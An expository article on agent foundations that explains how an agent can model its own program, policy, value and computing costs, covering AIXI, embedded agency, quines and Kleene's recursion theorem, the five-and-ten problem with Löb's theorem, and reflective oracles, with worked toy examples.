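# How an agent can model itself and measure its own efficiency against a theoretical standard

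## What a self-model is and what it can be compared with

A self-model is a part of an agent that represents the agent's own program, the choices it will make, how well those choices will turn out, or the resources its computing uses. The subject belongs mainly to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to choose well, and draws on computability theory, decision theory and reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from rewards). Researchers in these fields use self-models to study how far an agent falls short of a theoretical ideal and what would narrow the gap.

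### An agent with three options

*Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a controller that turns a solar panel to follow the sun. The controller's computing uses energy that would otherwise go to the grid, so its reward is the energy the panel gathers minus the energy used for computing.

Suppose the controller has three options one morning (the figures are invented). It can follow its present plan, which should export 40 units of energy by evening. It can first use one unit on a longer search, which has a 30% chance of finding a plan worth five more units. The expected gain is 1.5 units, or half a unit after subtracting the energy used. Or it can order a faster processor in exchange for 60 units, which might produce better plans that bring in two extra units a day for 100 days.

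Even a good weather model cannot supply these figures by itself. The 40 units depend on how well the controller will carry out its own plan, and the 30% is an estimate of how often its own search succeeds. The two extra units a day are harder to estimate because they depend on plans that the controller would compute on a machine it does not have. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) explains that an agent with limited resources cannot use them to calculate, in time to act, what it would calculate with greater resources. Hibbard proposes that the agent instead learn a model of its own results from its past and extrapolate. He cites Ferreira's finding that a chess program's rating rises with its search depth in a roughly regular way, so a programmer can predict the strength of an improved program before building it.

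*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) observes that the usual mathematical framework leaves out the agent's physical implementation, although an agent may well alter its implementation to gain computing power. The paper therefore recommends that the agent's model of the environment also include the agent's own implementation.

### Agents, policies and value

An agent and an environment take turns. In the notation of *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), the agent sends an action $a_t$ at step $t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ is the record of all actions and percepts before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ maps each history to probabilities over the next action. An environment $\nu$ maps each history and action to probabilities over the next percept.

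Two different programs, such as a lookup table and a slow planner, have the same policy if they choose the same action after every history, even though one may need a thousand times as much computation as the other. This difference between a policy and the program that implements it is much of what makes self-models interesting.

The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it can expect from a given point on:

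$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\;\middle|\;h_{<t}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that may happen when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the factor $1-\gamma$ only keeps the result between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, all rewards 459 or more steps ahead can together change the value by at most 0.01.

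Whether the controller should buy its processor can depend on how much it discounts future gains. At a discount factor of 0.98 a day, a hundred daily gains of two units are worth about 87 units now, more than the price of 60. At 0.96 they are worth about 49, less than the price, so two agents with identical self-models but different discount factors can rightly make opposite choices.

The action-value $Q_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}, a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards. The optimal value $V_\nu^*$ is the highest value that policies can reach in the environment, and the gap between it and the agent's own value is the simplest measure of how far the agent falls short. Much of the theory is based on a related measure, regret, which compares the reward an ideal agent would have obtained with the reward the agent actually obtained.

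### Four things a self-model can represent

The most literal self-model is a description of the agent's program. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that starts with axioms about itself. Some axioms specify how each instruction changes the contents of the machine's memory, such as the rule that a 64-bit instruction pointer increases by one each cycle unless a certain bit signals a jump. Others give the text of the initial program, the resources each instruction uses, what the designer knows of the environment and the utility to maximise. The agent searches for a proof that a particular rewrite of its code would yield more utility than leaving the code alone, and makes the change only if it finds one. Any method that improves an agent by proof needs this kind of self-model, because a proof has to start from exact statements about the code.

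A self-model can instead represent the agent's policy, predicting what the agent will do without describing the mechanism that produces its actions. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, an agent that keeps a weighted collection of policies that might be its own. Each time it acts, it reweights them by how well they predicted the action. If one policy gave the action a probability of 0.8 and another gave it 0.2, the first policy's weight relative to the second's increases fourfold. The agent then picks the action with the highest action-value, assuming that its later actions will follow its current forecast of itself. It can therefore compare actions in a single step instead of searching at length through possible futures. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) likens this to the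 way people plan future actions without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow. Policy self-models also give rise to the paradoxes of self-prediction.

To forecast how well it will do, an agent needs a model of its own value or ability. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies agents that estimate the reward from each choice as a number between 0 and 1. The running total of estimates minus rewards measures the agent's overconfidence. An agent that estimates 0.8 each time and receives 0.6 on average overestimates itself by 0.2 a round, and the theory requires this average to fall to zero or below in the long run. Kim and Lee's agent AIQI likewise predicts the return from each of its available actions, without a model of the environment. Value self-models are useful for both learning and testing because later results can refute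 a numerical forecast. Unlike program models, however, a record of past scores does not explain why the agent got those scores, so after a hardware change the agent can only extrapolate from the trend.

The last kind represents the resources that computing uses. In experiments on Atari games, Orenstein and colleagues let an agent choose both an action and how long to repeat it before deciding again, and subtracted a fixed penalty from its reward for every decision. The agent learned to make an average of 3.6 decisions a second, compared with 12 for the standard version, and scored higher on 75% of 46 games after training on the same number of decisions. This self-model is thin because the penalty appears only in the learned action-values, but it is enough to distinguish ways of acting that require many decisions from those that require few. Control of deliberation depends on such penalties.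 Its central quantity is the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision from further thinking, minus a penalty for that thinking. *Learning to select computations* (2017) takes this quantity from Russell and Wefald's earlier work. When no computation has positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

One agent may hold several of these models at once. The Gödel machine's axioms describe both its program and its costs, and the solar controller needs at least a value model and a cost model to compare its three options.

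### AIXI, the usual ideal

To know how far it falls short, an agent also needs something to fall short of. The ideal that recurs most often in this literature is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI does not know which environment it is in. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under that weighting. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

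$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a candidate environment, a program that outputs observations $o$ and rewards $r$ when a universal computer $U$ runs it on the agent's actions. The last sum runs over every program that would produce a given sequence of percepts, weighting each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the weight. Programs that contradict the agent's past percepts drop out. The bracket adds up the reward from the present step $k$ to the end of the agent's life at step $m$ (this version uses a fixed lifetime instead of discounting). The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might return and select the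 best action at each step, in chronological order.

Hutter proposes AIXI as a gold standard that practical programs should aim for, but AIXI may not have a self-model. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) suggests that self-awareness, in a technical sense, may require only having and using a model of oneself that includes aspects of one's own algorithm, and leaves open whether AIXI qualifies. AIXI's formula gives little reason to think it does, because the maxima over later actions assume that the agent will keep choosing perfectly, so the agent has no need to predict its own behavior.

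### Dualistic and embedded agents

AIXI is also a dualistic agent, meaning that it is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls it a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because no event in the environment can overwrite its policy.

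*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, seeing only the screen and acting only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, since nothing in the game can change his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She has no clean input and output channels, and she is smaller than her world, so she cannot store a full model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so she can study and improve herself, but her surroundings can also damage her. Alexei can treat the world as a function from his inputs to results and pick the best input. Emmy's action is itself a fact about the world, so it is much less clear what it means for her to compare it with the alternatives.

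Every physical agent, including the solar controller, is in Emmy's position. But a self-model alone does not make an agent embedded. Self-AIXI predicts its own actions, but Wyeth and Hutter note that it treats its policy and its environment as independent, so it learns nothing about one from the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent and its surroundings. If another agent runs similar software, such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, and may cooperate where a dualistic agent would not.

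The obvious way to embed AIXI is to have it predict actions and percepts as a single stream. Wyeth and Hutter found that this version can fail to learn even a simple environment that echoes the agent's last action. On some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident of the echo. An adversary chooses the actions in the proof, and the agent might never take them itself. A standard correction to the probabilities also restores learning in deterministic environments. Still, the result shows that guarantees for dualistic agents do not automatically hold for embedded ones.

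### Two difficulties with measuring from the inside

An agent could measure its shortfall by subtracting its own value from the ideal value, but it usually cannot compute the ideal. AIXI, for example, is uncomputable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI in its usual infinite-horizon form is not even computable in the limit, contrary to the description in Hutter's 2009 paper. This means that no program can output guesses that are sure to settle eventually on the right action. One reason is that no finite calculation can reliably detect an exact tie between two actions. A version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is computable in the limit if value is suitably defined, but no one can tell how long to wait for its guesses to settle.

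Even much less demanding ideals are out of reach. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a choice between a certain payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the $10^{100}$-th binary digit of π. Standard decision theory assumes that an agent knows every mathematical fact, so it offers no guidance beyond working out the digit and acting on it. An agent that cannot do so, and cannot guess better than chance, should value the digit at 0.5 and take the sure payoff. If the digit is 1, that agent still falls 0.4 short of the all-knowing ideal. The size of the shortfall therefore depends on the ideal, and an agent that wants to improve needs an ideal that accounts for what it can compute.

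The other difficulty is that the model is part of what it describes. The model's incompleteness alone does no great harm. Hibbard argues that his self-modelling agent avoids circularity because its limited history and resources let it learn only an approximate model of itself. But changing the model also changes what it describes. Kim and Lee's proof that AIQI learns to act almost optimally needs a grain of truth, meaning that the hypotheses the agent considers must include the correct forecast of its own returns. Those returns depend on the agent's actions, which depend on its forecasts, so changing the predictor changes the correct forecast. In the worst case, the environment rewards the agent for doing whatever it has predicted it will not do, and then no definite prediction can be correct if the agent acts on it.

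## How a program can contain a description of itself

A program can contain a description of itself by storing a description of everything except the description, and working out the missing piece when it runs. This avoids an apparent infinite regress. The description is part of the program, so a complete description would also have to describe itself, including the part that describes the description, and so on.

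### A program that prints itself

Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. This is one in the language Python:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text template for the whole program under the name `s`. In the template, `\n` stands for a line break, `%%` for a single percent sign, and `%r` for a quoted copy of the template itself. The second line inserts that copy and prints the result, which matches the program character for character.

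The program is 40 characters long, but the template takes up only 20 characters in memory. The template can be shorter than the program because the program uses it twice, once as the pattern to print and once as the text that fills the gap. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) gives a similar example and notes that the program never opens its source file. A program that read its own file would get the description from outside.

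The course notes *Recursion theorem* build the same thing as a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that uses a tape as its memory. Part A of the machine writes a description of part B on the tape. B must then add a description of A, but it cannot have one stored, because A already contains a description of B and the regress would start again. Instead, B constructs the description from the text on the tape, since A is the machine that writes that text, and puts it in front. The tape then describes the whole machine, and B can use this description in any further computation. A programmer can therefore add self-description to a program that does something else.

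### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this works for every computable task, a result now called his second recursion theorem. He stated and proved it in two lines of a short article (Moschovakis, 2010, *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*).

To state the theorem, give every program a number that encodes its text, and write $\varphi_e(y)$ for the result of running program $e$ on input $y$. Let $f$ be any computable function of two inputs. In the form that Kavvos (2016) gives in *Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion*, there is a program $e$ such that, for every $y$,

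$$\varphi_e(y) \simeq f(e, y)$$

The sign $\simeq$ means that either both sides give the same result or neither gives one. Kavvos calls $f$ a blueprint. It specifies what to do with a piece of code and an ordinary input, and the theorem guarantees that some program does this with its own code.

The proof uses the same idea as the quine. It needs a routine $S$ that builds an input into a program, so that $S(p, x)$ is the code of a program that takes $y$ and runs $p$ on $x$ and $y$ together. Write a program $p$ that takes $x$ and $y$ and computes $f(S(x,x), y)$. Then let $e = S(p,p)$, which gives

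$$\varphi_e(y) \simeq \varphi_p(p, y) \simeq f(S(p,p), y) \simeq f(e, y)$$

Here $p$ is the template, and $S(p,p)$ is the template with a copy of itself in the gap. Each step is mechanical, so a single program can convert any blueprint into the corresponding $e$. All ordinary programming languages meet the theorem's conditions, so a programmer can begin a program with "let $x$ be the code of this program" and know that such a program exists.

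*A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) lists several uses of the theorem. The blueprint $f(x,y) = x$ produces a program that prints its own text whatever its input. A blueprint that compares $x$ with $y$ produces a program that prints 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. The theorem also lets a program call itself in a language with no built-in recursion. For example, a blueprint for the factorial returns 1 if $y$ is 0, and otherwise runs program $x$ on $y-1$ and multiplies the result by $y$. On input 3, the resulting program runs its own code on 2, then 1, then 0, and returns 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 6.

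Kavvos points out that the factorial program uses its code only to get results, so any other factorial program would work as well. The self-recognising program, however, depends on its exact text. Likewise, an agent may need to know only its policy, or it may need its exact program, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does.

Another version of the theorem, which Hartley Rogers popularised, applies to procedures that rewrite programs. Let $f$ now be any computable procedure that turns each program's code into the code of some program. Then some program $e$ satisfies $\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}$, which means that the rewriting does not change what $e$ computes. One such program obtains its own code, applies $f$ to it and runs the result, so it already behaves as its rewritten version would. The Lawvere survey gives the example $f(n) = n+1$, for which some program computes the same function as the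 program with the next number, even though their codes differ. Any computable rewriting procedure therefore leaves at least one program computing the same function as before, although it could still make programs faster.

### Having the code without knowing the result

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) informally describes the program in Rogers's version as one that "knows its own index", meaning its source code. But having the code is different from being able to predict its output. Suppose a program obtains its code and, before answering, fully simulates itself on the same input to find its answer. The simulated copy does the same, as does the copy inside it, so none of them ever answers. If the program could finish in $T$ steps, the simulation would take at least $T$ steps and reporting the answer at least one more, which is a contradiction.

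The factorial program avoids this because each run of its code gets a smaller input, until the input 0 ends the chain. The program can still be slow, because the layers of interpretation accumulate. On input 3, it interprets its code on input 2, which interprets the code on input 1, which interprets it on input 0. The run on 0 is therefore three layers deep. If each layer makes the work ten times slower, that run takes 1,000 times as long as it would by itself. Kavvos mentions that the computer scientist Neil Jones, who experimented with putting the theorem to practical use, asked how a program can avoid accumulating these layers.

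Kleene's theorem still holds when self-simulation never ends, because both sides of its equation can have no result. For example, applying the theorem to the blueprint "run $x$ on $y$ and subtract the result from 1" gives a program $e$ with $\varphi_e(y) \simeq 1 - \varphi_e(y)$. No whole number equals 1 minus itself, so this program never produces a result.

A program can sometimes determine a property of its output without running itself. If the last step of its code doubles a whole number and prints it, the program can infer that any answer it prints will be even. But no method works for every program. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will print an even number. By Kleene's theorem, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then prints 1 if the result is "even" and 2 otherwise. The checker would be wrong about that program. Henry Gordon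 Rice proved in 1951 that the same limit applies to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* avoids such arguments by using reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that algorithms can query about their own behaviour.

Memory imposes another limit. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that an agent with a fully detailed model of its world would also need a fully detailed model of itself, as big as the whole agent. The quine is not a counterexample, because it reproduces only its fixed text, while a running agent's memory keeps changing. Suppose an agent has 1,000 bits of memory and uses 100 of them for a self-model. Each of the self-model's $2^{100}$ possible forms must then be shared by $2^{900}$ different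 memory states. A practical self-model therefore has to leave out detail, compress it by exploiting regularities, or support conclusions about the agent without simulating it in full.

### A planner that overlooks its own future behaviour

An agent can get an approximate self-model by learning from experience. In *World-models containing self-models*, a forum post of 3 March 2016, Daniel Dewey argues that this should not be very hard for computable agents, since they can learn about themselves along with the rest of the world. He begins with a design that fails to learn about itself. A planner learns to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action, then searches through sequences of actions and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. One action brings a moderately large reward but forces the planner to do nothing for the rest of the episode.

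The solar controller could face the same problem (the figures are again invented). Suppose it earns 4 units an hour by tracking the sun and 1 unit an hour by standing still, over a ten-hour day. Once a day, instead of tracking for an hour, it can earn 9 units by selling the battery charge that powers its processor. The processor then shuts down, and a backup circuit gives the command "stand still" every hour until evening. Tracking all day earns 40 units, while selling in the first hour brings the day's total to only 18. The best plan is to track for nine hours and sell in the last, which earns 45.

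The planner also predicts 45 units for selling in the first hour, because it assumes that it can still track afterwards. If it discounts later rewards even slightly, it prefers to sell at once. It then earns 18 units day after day without learning from the mistake. Its records for the hours after a sale all contain the command "stand still", and its model correctly predicts what follows that command. The model never predicts the command itself, because it takes actions as inputs.

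Dewey proposes that the planner also learn a second model, which predicts the next state from the current state alone. The planner's own behaviour affects which state comes next, so this model implicitly predicts that behaviour. To judge an action, the planner applies the first model once, then the second repeatedly. The forecast for selling in the first hour falls to the correct 18 units, and the controller tracks instead. Self-AIXI similarly chooses its current action freely but forecasts its later ones.

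*AI and self-modeling* (2016), a version of the post dated a day earlier, suggests that model-free systems would probably not have this problem. These systems learn the value of each action directly from the rewards that follow it. A model-free controller that tried both options on enough mornings would learn that selling first earns 18 units and tracking all day earns 40.

### The objection that the repair ignores the agent's code

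In a reply to the post, the researcher Jessica Taylor objected that the second model predicts the world by ignoring the agent. It learns what usually follows each state, but it cannot reason about the source code that produces the agent's behaviour. If something in the code affects the outcome, the agent cannot discover this until it runs that part of the code.

This could make the repaired controller lose a few units a day. Suppose it learned its second model from the records of an older program, which sold the charge on some mornings and otherwise tracked until evening. At the start of the ninth hour, the controller predicts 10 units from selling now and standing still for the last hour, but only 8 from tracking now, because in the records tracking in the ninth hour always led to tracking in the tenth. So it sells and finishes the day with 42 units. If it had tracked instead, its own decision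 rule would have made it sell in the tenth hour, for a total of 45. The controller could have worked this out from its code, but not from the records, and it won't collect records that show it as long as it keeps selling in the ninth hour.

Dewey doubted that Taylor had summarised the proposal accurately. The agent was meant to learn a model of the world that contains an approximate or precise model of the agent. Dewey accepted that using such a model would require a way to handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the results of calculations the agent has not done. But it still seemed possible to build a limited system that could, given enough evidence, eventually arrive at any computable hypothesis, including one that models the system itself to any desired precision.

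Taylor responded with a counting argument. Suppose an agent considers every hypothesis of up to $l$ bits and runs each for up to $t$ steps. There are roughly $2^l$ hypotheses, so the agent needs roughly $2^l \times t$ steps, while each hypothesis has only $t$. With $l = 3$ and $t = 10$, there are two one-bit hypotheses, four two-bit ones and eight three-bit ones, 14 in all. Running them takes 140 steps. A hypothesis that simulated the agent step by step would use up its 10 steps with at least 130 of the agent's steps left to simulate.

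The gap is much larger at more realistic sizes. If hypotheses can be up to 20 bits long and each runs for 1,000 steps, the agent needs about two billion steps, while each hypothesis gets only 1,000. Giving each hypothesis more time does not help, because the agent's total running time grows in the same proportion. Allowing longer hypotheses widens the gap, since each extra bit roughly doubles the agent's work.

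The argument rules out full simulation of the agent, but a hypothesis can still predict some of what the agent does. For example, "The controller tracks in the first hour" is a short hypothesis that takes almost no time to run, and it may well be true. According to Taylor, there was no theoretical understanding of how a small computation can reason about a much larger one. Taylor allowed that such reasoning might work without the theory, but saw signs that naive approaches would fail. Reflective oracles also had no obvious counterpart for agents with limited computing power.

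Dewey agreed that these were problems and suggested treating self-modelling as one case of the broader task of reasoning about hypotheses that are very large or that resemble the reasoner. Taylor saw it the same way and knew of no specific part of the problem that this left out.

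## What goes wrong when an agent predicts its own choice, and how predictions can be made consistent

Taylor's counting argument shows that there is a limit to how much of itself an agent can simulate. Self-predictions can also fail because the agent acts on them and so makes them false, which no amount of computing power would prevent.

### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and colleagues show this with a small decision problem, the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The agent chooses between a sure option, which pays 1/2, and a risky option. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program picks the sure option when run on this same problem, and 0 otherwise.

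Suppose the agent is deterministic, knows the value of both options and picks the more valuable one. If its program picks the sure option, the risky option is worth 1, so the agent picks the risky option. If its program picks the risky option, that option is worth 0, so the agent picks the sure one. Either way the agent does the opposite of what its program does, so no such agent can exist.

The Offer is easy to set up, and a program that always picks the sure option collects 1/2 every time. It can never collect the 1, because the risky option pays 1 only when the agent does not choose it. The contradiction arises because the all-knowing agent of standard decision theory also knows the output of its own program. If such an agent took the sure option, it would have to believe that it was passing up a larger payment.

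Ordinary games have the same basic features as the Offer, which Oesterheld and colleagues call extreme and unrealistic. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suppose that both players are deterministic programs with each other's source code. If both could predict perfectly, whichever player was going to lose would switch, so no pair of choices would be stable. Neither player can predict the other by running its program, because each program would run the other and neither would finish. A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any ordinary program will finish, does not help either, because a player that uses it is no longer an ordinary program.

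### The five-and-ten problem

Self-prediction can also go wrong when nothing in the environment works against the agent. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe two ways that knowing its own choice can confuse the agent.

An agent might judge the $5 bill by the money it expects given that it takes that bill. To calculate this, it has to divide by the probability that it takes the bill. If the agent is certain that it will take the $10, that probability is 0, and the calculation gives 0/0.

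The other involves proofs. Let the agent and its universe be two programs that contain each other's code, which quining makes possible. The universe returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of this form:

"If the agent returns 5, the universe returns $x$, and if the agent returns 10, the universe returns $y$."

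The agent returns 5 if it finds a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, and 10 otherwise. If the search is long enough, it always returns 5, even though the obvious values are $x = 5$ and $y = 10$, which would lead it to return 10.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable". Then

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

To show that its own proofs can be trusted, a proof system would have to prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$" for every statement $P$. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for statements that it can already prove. This limit also makes it hard for an agent to prove that a successor is trustworthy.

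The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as a quine uses its own text. Let $S$ be a sentence equivalent to "if $S$ is provable, then $P$". If $S$ is provable, the system can also prove that $S$ is provable, and together these give a proof of $P$. By assumption, if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true. So if $S$ is provable, then $P$ is true. This is equivalent to $S$, so the system has proved $S$. It can therefore prove that $S$ is provable, and $P$ follows.

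To apply the theorem to the agent, let $P$ be the statement "if the agent returns 5, the universe returns 5, and if the agent returns 10, the universe returns 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof.
2. The agent's search finds this proof, or another with $x$ greater than $y$, and the agent returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
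4. The agent does not return 10. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
5. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent's proof system can establish this from the code of the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The second half of $P$ is a false guide to action, because an agent that took the $10 would have $10. It is true only in the sense that logic counts an if-then statement as true when its "if" part is false, and that part is false only because the agent acts on $P$ and doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of $P$ spurious. Searching longer doesn't correct the error, because it makes the agent more likely to find this proof.

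The error arises partly because the agent is designed to take the $5 if it finds a certain proof and the $10 by default. An agent that instead searched the shortest proofs first, and acted on the first proof it found of any pair of values, would take the $10, since the correct values are easy to prove directly. But if someone replaced the universe with a program that does the same thing in a way that is harder to predict, the direct proof would become longer while the spurious one would hardly change, and the agent would find the spurious one first.

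### Exploration and limits on self-prediction

An agent can never be quite sure of its own choice, because its hardware might fail. This uncertainty keeps it from dividing by zero when it calculates what to expect from an action it is unlikely to take, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that it does not make those expectations sensible. They imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because a damaged agent would do other harmful things too. If that is why it goes left, it has learned nothing about the right-hand path.

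A better remedy is exploration, in which the agent sometimes takes each action on purpose. If it faces similar choices often enough, it will see that taking the $10 brings $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could prove that it would not explore this time, and the spurious argument could return. It could also treat exploratory rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about the other rounds. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent should take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take.

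An agent that explores gives up some reward even when exploration works. If it takes the $5 in 1% of 1,000 rounds, it loses about $50 of a possible $10,000. Exploration also needs repeated choices, so it does not help with a decision that comes only once.

A deeper problem is that an action may have different results when the agent takes it as a rare exception than when it takes it regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not have predicted it or sees it as an anomaly. But the interviewer would not hire an agent whose policy was to steal regularly.

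The Offer can show the same effect in numbers. Suppose the prediction comes from a separate run of the agent's program, which makes its own random choices. If the agent normally takes the sure option and explores the risky one in 1% of rounds, it finds that the risky option yields 0.99 on average. If it then makes the risky option its normal choice and explores the sure one in 1% of rounds, the risky option's average yield drops to 0.01.

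A stricter remedy is to forbid the agent from predicting its own choice. A dualistic agent treats its action as a free input to the world, so it compares $5 with $10 and takes the $10. But if the ban extends to later choices, the agent makes the same mistake as Dewey's planner, which sold its battery charge in the first hour because it overlooked what it would do afterwards. Self-AIXI avoids this mistake by applying the ban only to its present action.

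Even the narrower ban does not stop other things in the world from predicting the agent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a predictor might tell the agent its prediction. If the agent always does the opposite of what it hears, no predictor can tell it an accurate prediction. If several of the possible predictions would come true once the agent heard them, the predictor can steer the agent by choosing which of them to announce.

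### Reflective oracles

A different approach is to look for predictions that remain true after agents act on them. Fallenstein and colleagues do this with a reflective oracle $O$, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs which may themselves use the device. A question consists of a program $M$ and a number $p$, and asks whether $M$ returns 1 with probability greater than $p$. The answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For programs that always finish and return 0 or 1, the oracle must satisfy two conditions:

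$$\Pr(M^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(O(M,p) = 1) = 1$$

$$\Pr(M^O = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(O(M,p) = 1) = 0$$

Here $M^O$ is the program running with access to the oracle. If the program's probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities. Each call gets a fresh random answer.

To see why randomness helps, take a program that queries an oracle about whether it will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, the program returns 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ is less than 1/2, the program returns 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always answer 1, which would make $q$ equal to 1. If $q$ is more than 1/2, the oracle should always answer 0, which would make $q$ equal to 0. Only $q = 1/2$ is consistent, because the program then returns 1 exactly half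 the time, and the conditions allow either answer in that case.

The graph of the required answer against $q$ stays at 1 until $q = 1/2, drops vertically to 0, and stays there. A consistent oracle is a point where the required answer equals $q$, so it lies where the graph crosses the diagonal, at $q = 1/2$. If the oracle could answer only with a fixed yes or no, the graph would contain only the points $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, and neither lies on the diagonal.

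The proof that a reflective oracle exists applies the same idea to all questions at once. It uses an infinite table with an answer probability for every question and an output probability for every program. The two conditions and the steps of each program determine which revisions of the table are allowed. Where a program's probability exactly equals $p$, every answer probability is allowed, so the allowed revisions always form a set without gaps. An infinite-dimensional version of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some table is one of its own allowed revisions, and that table describes a reflective oracle.

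An agent with two actions can use the oracle to choose well with a single question. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the utilities of actions 0 and 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program $E$ that returns 1 with probability $(u_1 - u_0 + 1)/2$, which is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better on average. It asks the oracle whether $E$ returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then takes action 1 if the oracle answers 1 and action 0 if it answers 0. In the five-and-ten problem, let taking the $5 be action 0, with utility 0.5, and taking the $10 be action 1, with utility 1. $E$ then returns 1 with probability 0.75, so the oracle must answer 1 and the agent takes the $10.

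Fallenstein and colleagues' oracle makes predictions consistent, but it does not show how the agent could work out for itself what taking each bill would lead to. That question causes the trouble in the five-and-ten problem. They give the agent a program that takes an action and returns the outcome, so the agent never has to reason about an action that it can prove it will not take.

### The Offer with a random prediction

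The same construction gives a consistent answer to the Offer if the prediction comes from a separate run of the agent's program. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes the risky option. The separate run picks the sure option with probability $1-p$, so the risky option pays $1-p$ on average:

- If $p$ is less than 1/2, the risky option pays more than 1/2, so the agent should always take it.
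- If $p$ is more than 1/2, it pays less than 1/2, so the agent should never take it.
- If $p$ is exactly 1/2, both options pay 1/2 on average, and the agent has no reason to change.

The agent therefore takes each option half the time and earns 1/2 on average. The prediction has to be independent of the agent's random choices, because if it copied them, the agent would earn nothing whenever it took the risky option.

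A consistent choice need not be the best policy. Averaged over both options, an agent that takes the risky one with probability $p$ earns

$$\frac{1-p}{2} + p(1-p) = (1-p)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+p\right)$$

This is highest at $p = 1/4$, where the agent earns 9/16, or about 0.56. A designer who could fix the agent's policy from outside would choose this value. The agent would not keep to it, because at $p = 1/4$ the risky option yields 0.75 and the agent would want to take it every time. It judges each action by what would happen if the action changed but the prediction stayed the same, which is the rule of causal decision theory. The agent therefore falls short by 1/16 if the standard is the best policy, but not at all if the standard is the best action against a given prediction.

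There can also be more than one consistent prediction. In another invented case, an agent earns 1 if it and a separate run of its program both take action 1, 0.5 if both take action 0, and nothing if they differ. An oracle that makes the agent always take action 1 is consistent, and so is one that makes it always take action 0. In the second case the agent earns half as much, but it would earn nothing if it switched and the other run did not.

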